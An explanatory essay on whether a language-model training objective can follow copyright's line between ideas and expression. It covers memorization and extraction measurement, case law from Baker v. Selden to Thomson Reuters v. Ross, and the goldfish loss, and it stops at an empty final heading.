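# Can a training objective encode the legal line between learning ideas and copying expression?

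## How language models learn text and what copyright protects

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by running an enormous amount of existing writing through it and adjusting it to improve its predictions. Much of that writing is under copyright, which gives authors control over copies of their work. Copyright protects only a work's expression, the original way the author put things, which includes the wording and sometimes the details of a plot or a character. Anyone can use the work's ideas. In this field, "idea" is shorthand for everything copyright leaves unprotected: facts, methods, themes, and stock elements.

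Human readers mostly learn ideas without copying expression, and they do so without thinking about it. Someone can read a history of the First World War and use its facts and argument to write another. A language model can learn the facts too, but it sometimes also memorizes whole paragraphs and reproduces them word for word when prompted. Several research groups have responded by changing the training objective, which is the score that training is designed to improve. Some leave chosen words out of the score so that the model learns from a text without being able to repeat it. Whether such a change can follow copyright's line between ideas and expression depends on how the ordinary objective works and on what courts mean by copying.

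### Predicting the next token

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for each token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the function again.

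The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. After "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", many people would guess "foolishness". Some remember the novel, while others have never read it and infer from the context that an opposite of "wisdom" comes next. Both groups give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show whether a person remembered the word or inferred it.

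Training begins with random weights. The training program runs a text through the model, checks the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, and nudges the weights so that those tokens become more probable. The size of the error is the loss. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, write the standard version for a text of $N$ tokens as

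$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for the token at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ for all the tokens before it. In words, the loss is the average negative log-probability of each token given those before it. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds zero, and a token that it thought very unlikely adds a lot.

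An invented sentence shows what lowers this number: "Paris, the capital of France, slept under a bruised sky." A reader can predict "of" after "the capital" from grammar alone, and "France" from geography. But "bruised" was the writer's choice, and even a reader who knew everything about English and Paris would not have predicted it. The table shows how much each of these three tokens adds to the loss, using made-up but plausible probabilities and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

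| Token | Untrained model | Model that knows English and geography | Model that has memorized the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| of | 10.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| France | 10.4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| bruised | 10.4 | 6.9 | 0.01 |
| Average | 10.4 | 2.3 | 0.01 |

The average loss drops when the model learns grammar and a fact, and drops again when it learns this particular sentence. Both count as progress because this average is the training program's only measure. The middle column shows that once the model has learned the grammar and the facts, nearly all the remaining loss comes from "bruised", so the model can reduce its loss on this sentence much further only by learning the author's wording.

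One appearance in a huge dataset usually moves the weights too little for that to happen. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the chance rises with the number of weights, duplicates in the data, repeated training on the same example, and how unusual the example is. Following the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann, the Office says that the patterns a model learns can be highly abstract, highly specific or anywhere in between, and that nothing in the training process confines the model to one level. It also reports a test of Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's famous nonsense sentence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given "Colorless", the model assigned "green" a probability of 20%, and it assigned each later word more than 90%. General knowledge of English would not produce those numbers. Multiplied together, they give at least a one-in-seven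 chance that the model would produce the whole sentence from the word "Colorless" alone.

### Memorization and extraction

Researchers say a model has memorized a training text when its weights give that text an unusually high probability, high enough that the model could reproduce it. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) warn lawyers that "memorization" is a technical term, not a comparison with a student cramming for an exam.

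Lowering the standard loss on a passage is mathematically the same as raising the chance that the model generates it verbatim. The probability of generating a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and taking the logarithm turns that product into the sum used in the loss. When a program samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, the chance of generating exactly a given passage of $n$ tokens is $e^{-n\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average loss per token, measured with natural logarithms. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 99%, the model generates the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, the figure is about 0.5%. Better engineering of the same objective would therefore not remove memorization, although more varied data and fewer duplicates make it rarer.

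Extraction means getting a model to output text it has memorized, so it is a narrower notion than memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that a model can encode a sequence without reliably reproducing it under any prompt, so a failed extraction attempt doesn't prove that the model never memorized the text.

Most experiments use a prefix-and-suffix test. The researcher gives the model the first part of a stretch of training text (the prefix) and compares what it generates with the real continuation (the suffix). Each part is commonly fifty tokens long, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Hans and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model takes its most probable token at every step, yielding one fixed answer per prefix. More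 recent work, as *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) describes it, computes the probability that the model gives to the true suffix instead of looking only for an exact match. Greedy decoding could miss a passage that the model might otherwise print one time in five, because some other word was slightly more likely at one position.

Researchers then have to decide how closely an output must match the original to count as a copy. An exact-match rate counts only the suffixes that the model reproduces perfectly. ROUGE-L gives partial credit, with a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. Suppose the true suffix is "slept under a bruised sky" and the model writes "slept beneath a bruised sky". Exact match counts this as a failure, while ROUGE-L, counting words as tokens, gives 0.8. If the model writes "lay asleep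 below purple clouds", ROUGE-L gives 0, although the image is much the same. In longer passages, common words like "the" and "of" also raise the score, so a middling score means little without a comparison score from a model that never saw the text.

Extraction tests in general need that comparison. Any capable model will repeat a paragraph that a user has just pasted into the prompt, whether or not it trained on that paragraph. A good predictor will also finish some short passages correctly without having seen them before. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages with ten-token suffixes. It reproduced suffixes that it had never trained on about 24% as often as suffixes that it had. To account for this, they run the same procedure on matched text from outside the training data, and claim memorization only where the model's probability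 for the training text is too high for predictability to explain.

How much text models memorize is disputed. AI companies told the U.S. Copyright Office that memorization is rare and unintended, and Meta cited research that put the rate for one model, GPT-J 6B, at about 1%. This did little to reassure the Office. The model's training set, the Pile, holds more than 200 million documents, so even 1% is a lot of text.

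### Reproduction, similarity and fair use

U.S. law separates expression from ideas by statute. Section 102 of *Title 17* of the U.S. Code protects original works of authorship in tangible form, but not any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle or discovery, however the author described it. The section provides no test for separating ideas from expression in a given book, so judges have developed tests case by case.

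*17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* gives the copyright owner several exclusive rights, of which the most important for language models is the right to reproduce the work in copies. The U.S. Copyright Office describes this right as covering the protected elements of a work in whole or in part, including non-literal copies with significant variations, as long as they are substantially similar to the original. The right can apply when a developer collects and stores the training set, when text is loaded in batches during training, when the finished weights contain memorized passages, and when the model outputs them. A new training objective can only affect the weights and the output, because the developer still has to copy a work to train on it.

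Substantial similarity is the test of whether a later work took enough protected expression to infringe. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), a dispute over telephone directories, the U.S. Supreme Court required a claimant to show ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original elements of the work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, divided the copying requirement in two in *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020). The estate of the guitarist Randy Wolfe, which lost the case, claimed that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" came from his song "Taurus". It had to prove that Led Zeppelin copied the song and that the band unlawfully took protected material. Substantial similarity is part of the second requirement. Two histories are not substantially similar just because they give the same dates for the same battles, since copyright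 does not protect facts.

Someone who arrives at the same lines without copying them has not infringed, however close the match, because copyright law allows independent creation. Direct evidence of copying is hard to find, so claimants usually argue from the defendant's access to the work and from similarities too striking to be coincidence. The matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues propose serves a similar purpose in experiments by separating matches that come from the training text from matches that any good predictor would have made. The parallel is limited because training on a book gives a model access to it, and the developer would presumably struggle to convince a court that the resemblance was an accident.

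Fair use is a defence to copying that would otherwise infringe. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, reports that it remains unsettled whether the defence covers training generative models. Lemley and Cooper put the number of pending suits over generative AI at more than a hundred, and most of them challenge the training itself. Two federal trial judges in California accepted the defence for language models in 2025. That year a Delaware court rejected it for Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to develop a competing research tool. The Third Circuit appeals court upheld the Delaware decision in September 2026, and Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms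 Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on AI training and fair use. The judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

### From token probabilities to works

The standard loss is a number computed from the token probabilities that one set of weights assigns to one text. A court deciding on infringement compares two works and considers some evidence of how the later one was made. It must decide which parts of the earlier work are expression, whether the defendant copied them, and whether the later work contains enough of them to matter. The loss has no term that distinguishes a word that is the writer's own, such as "bruised", from one that belongs to everybody, such as "France". Adding such a term would not be enough, because a single adjective is far too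 little for copyright to protect. Copyright protects larger stretches of original material, and it can protect them even when every word has been changed.

The doctrine of independent creation suggests comparing a trained model with one that never saw the work. The question is then whether anyone can write a function of token probabilities that meets two conditions. A model trained to minimize it should learn what copyright does not protect in the work about as well as it would under the standard loss. That model should also be no more likely than one that never saw the work to produce something substantially similar to the work's expression.

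## What courts treat as idea and as expression

Anyone writing such a function must first specify which parts of a work are free to copy. Judges have been deciding this for more than a century, in disputes over account books, plays, telephone directories and software, but their rules are easier to apply to finished works than to a stream of tokens.

### Systems and stories

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, which excludes ideas, systems and methods from copyright, dates from 1976, but lawyers usually trace the principle to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a Supreme Court case about bookkeeping. Charles Selden had written a book explaining how to lay out a whole period's accounts on one page or two facing pages, and he included blank forms with ruled lines and headings. Baker sold account books with similar forms, and Selden's widow sued and lost. The Court held that copyright covered Selden's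 explanation of the system, but that only a patent could give anyone an exclusive right to use the system itself. Since people could not keep accounts his way without similar forms, they were free to use the forms too.

A language model that learned Selden's bookkeeping system could lay out a ledger much like his without infringing, as long as it did not repeat his explanation of the system.

The line is harder to draw for stories, because a plot has no practical function that would separate it from the way it is told. The leading case is *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, decided in 1930 by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Anne Nichols had written *Abie's Irish Rose*, a hit play in which a Jewish man secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman, their fathers rage at each other, and the grandchildren reconcile the families. Universal then made *The Cohens and the Kellys*,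 a film with a feud between a Jewish and an Irish family, a secret marriage and a reconciliation.

Judge Learned Hand began by rejecting the view that copyright covers only the exact text, since a plagiarist could then escape by making trivial changes. But he noted that one can summarize a play in less and less detail until only a general statement of its subject remains. Somewhere in that series, the summary stops being the author's property and becomes an idea that anyone can use. "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can," he wrote. He ruled for Universal because the play and the film shared only a theme and some familiar character types.

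The standard training loss is computed on the exact words, the lowest level in Hand's series of abstractions. Copyright protects the exact words too, but it also protects more abstract levels of a work, up to a point that Hand declined to specify.

### Facts, forced wording and stock elements

Much of a work can be free to copy, even word for word. In *Feist*, the telephone-directory case, Feist Publications had copied 1,309 of Rural Telephone's listings, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. These entries proved the copying, but Rural still lost. The Supreme Court held that a work is original only if its author created it independently and with at least a little creativity. Names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and putting them in alphabetical order takes no creativity. Rural's effort in collecting them made no difference. The Court added, though,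 that a less obvious choice or arrangement of facts can be original even when every fact in it is free to copy.

Courts also refuse to protect wording that the idea forces on the writer, a rule they call merger. The law firm Paul Weiss gives two extremes. Writers can express the idea of a murder mystery in thousands of ways, but there is practically only one way to write e=mc². Merger can also apply when there are a few ways to express an idea. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), Frank Morrissey owned the copyright in a set of sweepstakes rules, and Procter & Gamble had published a nearly identical rule. The appeals court for New England found no infringement because the subject was so narrow that a few people could have used up all the sensible wordings by copyrighting one each.

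Anyone may copy stock elements, for a similar reason. Lawyers call them *scènes à faire*, meaning scenes that the subject practically requires. In *Walker v. Time Life Films* (1986), a former New York police officer who had written a book about his South Bronx precinct sued the makers of a film set there. The Second Circuit held that copyright did not protect the drunks, prostitutes, vermin and derelict cars that appeared in both works, because any realistic story about police work in that neighbourhood would include them.

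The Second Circuit combined these rules into one procedure in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A programmer who had left Computer Associates for Altai used his old employer's code for about 30% of a new Altai program. When Altai's managers found out, they had other programmers rewrite those parts without looking at Computer Associates' code. The court had to decide whether the rewritten version still infringed.

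Its test, which the rewritten version passed, has three steps. In the abstraction step, a judge describes the program at several levels, from the individual instructions up to its overall purpose, much as Hand had described plays. In the filtration step, the judge removes from each level whatever copyright doesn't protect: elements dictated by efficiency (a form of merger), elements dictated by hardware or industry practice (the software version of stock elements), and anything in the public domain. In the comparison step, the judge asks whether the defendant copied any of what is left, and how much that part matters to the original program as a whole.

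Courts use the full procedure mostly for software. Tests for novels and films vary by circuit, but all of them require judges to do some filtering. Filtering takes knowledge from outside the work. A judge who has only the plaintiff's code cannot tell whether efficiency dictated a routine or whether the programmer took it from a textbook.

### Eleven words in Europe

The best-known EU case on copying small amounts of text is *Infopaq*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2009. Infopaq was a Danish company that monitored newspapers for its clients. Its staff scanned the papers, and software turned the images into text, searched for the client's keywords, and printed each keyword with the five words on either side. The Danish newspaper publishers' association said Infopaq needed permission for these eleven-word extracts.

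The Court held that copyright does not protect single words. An author is creative in choosing, ordering and combining words, so an eleven-word extract can count as a reproduction if it contains the author's own intellectual creation. The Court left the Danish courts to decide whether these extracts met that test. It added that many short extracts from one article could together reproduce much of the article.

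Eleven English words are perhaps fifteen tokens. The usual extraction test counts only matches of fifty tokens, so a model could reproduce an eleven-word passage and still score zero.

### One scene at four levels

Suppose a short story begins like this:

> The lighthouse keeper stopped winding the clock the week his brother drowned. When the inspector came in March and asked the time, Aldo held up the lamp-oil ledger and said it was forty-one gallons past October.

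A later writer, or a language model, might take this scene at any of four levels.

| Level | What the later text contains | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | The two sentences as they stand | Expression |
| Close paraphrase | After his brother's drowning the keeper let the clock run down. An inspector visiting in March wanted to know the hour, and Aldo showed him the oil accounts and answered that it was October plus forty-one gallons. | Expression |
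| Detailed plot | In new sentences, a grieving keeper lets his clock stop, measures time by the oil he burns, and gives an official the date in gallons. | Uncertain |
| Theme | Grief changes a person's sense of time. | Idea |

The exact words easily meet the *Feist* standard, and merger does not apply, because there are many other ways to write about a bereaved lighthouse keeper. An American court would still ask how much the copier took. Two sentences may be too little to infringe if they come from a long novel, but probably not if they make up most of a very short story. Under *Infopaq*, a court could look at even smaller pieces. The last eleven words, beginning with "the lamp-oil ledger", could well count as the author's own creation, but almost anyone could have written "When the inspector came in March and asked the time, Aldo", which is also eleven words long.

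The close paraphrase shares few sequences of words with the original. This would hardly help the copier, because the paraphrase keeps every detail in the same order and changes only the wording, as the plagiarist Hand described would.

At the level of detailed plot, filtration removes most of the elements. Keepers really did burn oil and record how much they used, so those are facts. Lonely lighthouse keepers and drowned brothers are stock elements. The stopped clock appears earlier in Dickens's *Great Expectations*, where Miss Havisham stops all her clocks at the moment she learns that her fiancé has deserted her. That leaves a man who counts the months in gallons and answers an official that way. Judges might disagree about whether this is a clever idea, free for anyone to use, or protected expression at the heart of the scene. If the later story followed the original through a dozen incidents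 of this kind in the same order, its writer would face a much stronger infringement claim.

The theme is free, and nobody would seriously argue otherwise.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Judges had to apply most of these doctrines to AI training data in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service that lawyers use to search court opinions. Nobody owns the text of the opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. In the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) writes that the editors are instructed to keep a headnote under 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's own language, but include enough context for someone who hasn't read the opinion.

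Ross wanted to build a search engine that would take a legal question in plain English and return passages from opinions that answered it. To do this, it needed examples of questions with good and bad answers. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then hired LegalEase, whose lawyers and subcontractor wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to that headnote. LegalEase instructed the drafters in a guide not to simply copy and paste.

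The finished product showed users none of this. It searched about ten million opinions, all free of copyright, and returned passages from them without writing any text of its own.

Thomson Reuters accused Ross of infringing 21,787 headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2025), the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, explains that he compared three texts for each of 2,830 of them: the memo question, the headnote, and the judicial opinion. Because the real questions and headnotes are sealed, he made up an example from *Feist*. In it, the opinion defines an original work at some length, the headnote shortens the definition to a sentence, and the question is that sentence with "Does" at the front and a question mark at the end.

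If a question closely matches a headnote that differs from the opinion, the drafter almost certainly worked from the headnote. The opinion served as a control, much like the matched text from outside the training data that Cooper and colleagues use to separate memorization from good prediction. Ross's own expert had reported that the questions in this batch closely resembled the headnotes and that the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas still read them all. For 2,243, he found the copying so obvious that no reasonable jury could disagree, and he left the other 587 for trial.

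Finding copying did not settle infringement, because Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to be original. In 2023 Bibas partly agreed, saying that originality depended on how much of a headnote's wording overlapped with the opinion, and he left that question to a jury. By 2025 he had changed his mind and compared an editor to a sculptor, who makes something original by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. On this view, even a headnote that quotes the opinion word for word can be original, because the editor chose which words to keep. He still denied Thomson Reuters summary judgment on the word-for-word headnotes, because a matching question could just as easily have come from the opinion.

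Bibas also accepted that the less protectable expression a work contains, the closer a later work must be to count as substantially similar. He found the 2,243 questions close enough. He rejected the stock-elements defence because nothing about an opinion requires summarising it in these particular headnotes.

The four fair use factors split evenly. Ross won on the nature of the work, because headnotes are less creative than novels, and on the amount taken, because Bibas looked at what Ross made available to the public, which included no headnotes. Thomson Reuters won on the purpose of the use and on market harm, which weigh more. Ross had used the headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw, and the copying also threatened a potential market for legal training data. Ross relied on older cases in which courts had let programmers copy software to study it. Bibas answered that those programmers had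 to copy the code to reach the unprotected ideas in it, whereas Ross could have written its own questions from the opinions.

The Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026 that the headnotes were original and that Ross's use was not fair. Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial...* (2026), she reasoned that an editor had to decide which legal issue each headnote would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to describe the point accurately and briefly. Those decisions supplied the small amount of creativity that *Feist* requires. She considered the use "minimally transformative at best" because training a program on the headnotes was only an intermediate step towards a competing service.

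#### The dispute over merger

Ross's first question on appeal, as listed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, was whether a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding is copyrightable. Ross's side argued for merger roughly as follows. A headnote is useful only if it is accurate, and creative wording risks changing the law. A good editor therefore stays close to what the judge wrote, so the better the headnote, the less original expression the editor adds. Bibas had dealt with merger in three sentences, ending with the point that there are many ways to express a point of law. The editorial choices that convinced the Third Circuit of originality also count against merger, because they show that the editor could have worded the headnote differently.

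Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that speaks for authors who want their work widely read, disagrees with the Third Circuit's decision. It filed a brief supporting Ross (Authors Alliance, 2025), and its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) is subtitled "The Court Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use".

The 2,243 headnotes are some evidence for the courts' side. Bibas picked them because their wording differed from the opinion's, so each point of law had at least two wordings, the judge's and the editor's. That rules out the strict form of merger, in which only one wording exists, but not the form in *Morrissey*, where a handful existed and courts still left them free for anyone to use. Whether that form applies depends on how many accurate summaries of a holding fit into 800 characters, a question of degree that three sentences from Bibas do not settle.

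In another case, according to Justia's *Silvertop Associates Inc. v. Kangaroo Manufacturing Inc* (2019), the same court found no merger in a banana costume because there are many other ways to make a costume look like a banana. But Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Pyrotechnics Management Inc v. XFX Pyrotechnics LLC* reports that, for a set of digital messages for controlling fireworks, the court held that the message format was an uncopyrightable idea and the individual messages were too unoriginal to protect. Headnotes fall somewhere between these two cases, and I think reasonable lawyers could put them on either side.

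Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports.

Ross lost even though its product never showed anyone a headnote. The infringing copies were the memo questions, which people had typed before any training began, so no change to the training objective would have removed them. The judges did not have to decide whether the trained system itself contained copies of the headnotes.

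### A rule for labelling tokens

A token-level objective would need a rule that labels each token in a text as "idea", which the model trains on, or "expression", which it doesn't. One can try to write that rule from these doctrines.

Merger is the natural place to start, because it already concerns how much choice a writer had. A first version would label a token "idea" if anyone conveying the same idea would have had to use it, and "expression" if the writer could have chosen something else. A second language model that has never seen the work, called a reference model, offers a way to estimate this. If it gives the token a high probability, the writer presumably had little choice:

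$$
\text{label}(x_i)=\begin{cases}\text{idea} & \text{if } P_{\text{ref}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \ge \tau\\ \text{expression} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability and $\tau$ is a threshold the developer picks, say 0.5. The rule does well on the sentence about Paris, labeling "of" and "France" as ideas and "bruised" as expression.

The rule does badly on a telephone directory. A reference model that hasn't learned a subscriber's number gives each correct digit a probability of about 10%, so the rule labels the digits as expression. Under *Feist*, they are free to copy. The same problem arises with any fact the reference model hasn't learned, and those are the facts most worth learning from a new text. The tokens that the rule leaves for training are mostly ones a model could predict anyway. A word can be unpredictable because the author invented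 it or because it reports a new fact, and its probability doesn't distinguish the two.

The rule would still fail with a better estimate of the writer's choices, because the number of alternatives depends on how one states the idea. In the lighthouse scene, if the idea is that Aldo gives the date as a quantity of lamp oil, he needs a unit, and "gallons" is nearly forced. If the idea is that grief changes a person's sense of time, the writer need not mention oil at all. The same token is idea under one description and expression under the other, and Hand's point was that no principle determines which description is right. The merger dispute in *Ross* also depends on how the idea is stated, because there are many ways to convey a general point of law but far fewer to convey one judge's holding briefly and exactly.

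The label also depends on who wrote the words first. Anyone may copy a sentence from a court opinion. But if a Westlaw editor selects that sentence as a headnote, the headnote is, in Bibas's view, an original work, even though the judge wrote every word. The two strings are identical, so a function that takes only the text as input must give them the same label. To label them differently, it would need data on where each copy came from and who had written what before. Developers could supply some of this data, for instance by marking court opinions and old books as free to copy. But training sets collected from the web are full of unattributed quotations, and the text alone doesn't show whether an author who wrote "stopped winding the clock" took the image from Dickens.

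The hardest part to build into a training objective is the comparison between works. A court decides whether someone took too much by looking at the later work, which doesn't exist yet during training. The answer depends on how much of the original appears in the later work, how important that part was, and how much of the original was protectable. Labeling individual tokens as idea or expression doesn't settle the question either. A directory can contain only facts, so that every token deserves the label "idea", and copyright can still protect the selection as a whole if the editor chose the entries with some imagination.

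One could pay lawyers to label the text instead of using a formula, but Bibas's experience suggests that this would be difficult. He had the three texts side by side and an expert's report that the whole batch matched, yet he still left about one headnote in five for a jury. He had also reversed himself within two years on what makes a headnote original. The texts were short, he knew the field well, and he was labelling whole headnotes, which is easier than labelling tokens.

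A developer can still use a rough rule and choose which way it errs. Raising $\tau$ makes the rule label more tokens as expression, so the model learns less of the author's wording but also fewer of the facts. If $\tau$ is above 1, the rule labels everything as expression and the model learns nothing from the work. At lower settings, some of the tokens left for training will convey the plot, which copyright can also protect.

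## Choosing tokens to leave out of the loss

A developer can also skip the labelling and leave out tokens without asking what any of them means. Hans and colleagues took this route with the goldfish loss, whose name plays on the fish's reputation for forgetting. It adds a mask $G$ to the standard loss, with a 1 or a 0 for each token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

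Only tokens with $G_i = 1$ count towards the loss, and $|G|$ is the number of these tokens. The developer picks a number $k$, and the mask leaves out about one token in $k$. Hans and colleagues mostly use $k=4$, which leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of the loss. A very large $k$ leaves out almost none, so the result is nearly the same as the standard loss.

Masked tokens stay in the text as context. If "bruised" is masked in "slept under a bruised sky", the model still processes the whole sentence, so it is trained to predict "sky" after "bruised" but not "bruised" after "slept under a". When the finished model generates text and reaches "slept under a", it has only general patterns of English to draw on and will probably produce a word like "grey". The context then differs from the training text, which makes the author's next words less likely too.

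### Masking the same passage the same way

Popular passages appear many times in web data, with different headers, adverts and attributions around them. A mask has to cover the same tokens in every copy, because the model can learn a token from any copy where it is left unmasked.

Hans and colleagues compare three masks. The static mask leaves out every $k$th token, counting from the start of the training sequence. Since a passage rarely starts at the same position in two documents, the mask usually leaves out different tokens in different copies. The random mask leaves out a new random selection each time. If a passage appears 50 times and $k=4$, each of its tokens counts towards the loss 37.5 times on average, and almost no token is left out every time.

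The hashed mask depends on the text itself. A hash function turns the $h$ tokens before position $i$ into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens. If the number is below $1/k$, the mask leaves token $i$ out of the loss. The mask therefore either always leaves out or always keeps the token that follows those $h$ tokens, in any document and at any position.

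Models are good at assembling a passage from incomplete copies. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) built training sets that shared no run of $n$ tokens with a target passage, for various values of $n$. In one version the model saw only shorter pieces of the passage and still learned to complete the whole passage word for word. This suggests that random masking should fail badly on repeated text. In the comparison by Hans and colleagues, however, it did only slightly worse than the other masks at the same $k$, so the case for hashing rests more on the reasoning than on that measurement.

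The developer also has to choose $h$, the width of the hash. Hans and colleagues give the example of the phrase "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". If each word is one token, seven tokens come before "Power". With $h=7$, every text that uses the full phrase produces the same hash, and if that hash falls below $1/k$, the model never trains on "Power" in that position. With $h=13$, the hash also includes the six tokens before the phrase. Those differ from article to article, so the model trains on "Power" in most articles.

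A very wide hash causes other problems. The first tokens of a document don't have enough text before them to compute it, and a small edit affects more of the mask, since changing one word in a copy of an article can change the mask at each of the next $h$ positions. Hans and colleagues chose 13 because overlaps of 13 tokens are rare enough that other researchers treat them as a sign that test questions have leaked into training data. They also advise removing invisible differences, such as soft hyphens and non-breaking spaces, before hashing. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a later family of open models trained with a width of 50, reports that small differences between copies defeated the mask.

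### How long a passage survives

Some arithmetic from Hans and colleagues shows why a mask that leaves most of a text in the loss can still stop a model from reciting it. Suppose a model has memorized a passage so well that it gives each token a probability $p = 0.999$. It reproduces $n$ tokens in a row with probability $p^n$, which for 256 tokens is 77.4%. Now mask a third of the tokens ($k=3$), and suppose the model gives each masked token a probability $q = 0.95$ from general knowledge. The probability becomes

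$$p^{2n/3}\,q^{n/3}$$

which for 256 tokens is 1.06%. For 16 tokens, though, it is still 75.3%, against 98.4% without the mask. The table adds a 50-token passage, the usual length of the suffix in extraction tests, and a column where the model has only an even chance on each masked token.

| Passage length | No mask | Masked, $q=0.95$ | Masked, $q=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 98.4% | 75.3% | 2.5% |
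| 50 tokens | 95.1% | 41.1% | 0.001% |
| 256 tokens | 77.4% | 1.06% | practically 0 |

Most of the protection comes from masked tokens that are hard to guess. If the mask falls on "under" or "a", the model easily fills the gap and continues to "bruised", which it has learned. At $k=4$ the mask misses any particular word three times in four, so the model will often reproduce a short phrase built around one striking word. It could easily reproduce an extract as long as the ones in *Infopaq*, but a passage of several hundred tokens almost always has a masked token that the model gets wrong.

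### The 2024 experiments

Hans and colleagues first tried to provoke as much memorization as they could. They took Meta's pretrained Llama 2 7B and trained it further, making 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles of about 2,000 tokens each. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the standard loss and none with the goldfish loss at $k=4$. Measured by ROUGE-L, the sequences that the goldfish-trained model shared with the articles were still about twice as long as those from a model that had not been trained on them.

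They ran a similar test on the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. Given the opening sentence up to "perfectly normal, thank", the standard model continued with Rowling's text. The goldfish model wrote "you", ended the sentence, and continued with its own lines about horrible families, witches and wizards. It first departed from the original by omitting "very", a word the mask had not excluded from the loss. The mask evidently also weakens the model's memorization of neighbouring tokens.

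The second experiment was closer to ordinary training. Hans and colleagues trained a model with 1.1 billion weights from scratch on 20 billion tokens, mostly web text used only once. They mixed in 2,000 Wikipedia passages of 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, each repeated 50 times at random points. They also trained a control model on web text alone. At $k=3$ and $k=4$, the goldfish models' ROUGE-L scores on the repeated passages mostly overlapped with the control's.

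They also checked whether the mask stopped the recitation. With the hashed mask at $k=4$, the model's output eventually diverged from the original text in all 2,000 passages, and in 81.4% of them it first diverged at a masked token. If the errors had fallen at random, about 25% would have. At $k=128$, where the mask removes fewer than 1% of tokens, 40.8% of the first errors still fell on masked tokens. This is strong evidence that the model fails at the tokens the mask has hidden.

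These models were small, and larger ones memorize more, so Hans and colleagues left open whether the method would work on models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) later tested it on models with up to 8 billion weights and still found a large effect.

#### What it costs

Hans and colleagues found no consistent difference between the goldfish models and the standard model on a set of common benchmarks. The most informative result came from BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions. The control model, which had seen none of the Wikipedia passages, did poorly, and adding the passages helped the goldfish models as much as the standard model. So the goldfish models learned something useful from text they could not recite, although BoolQ doesn't test the specific facts in those 2,000 passages.

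The main drawback is extra computation. The model has to process the masked tokens but learns nothing from predicting them. To get 20 billion tokens that count toward the loss, a developer using $k=4$ has to run 26.7 billion through the model. Hans and colleagues found that when they made up the difference with longer training or larger batches, the goldfish model predicted new text about as well as the standard one.

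#### What still leaks

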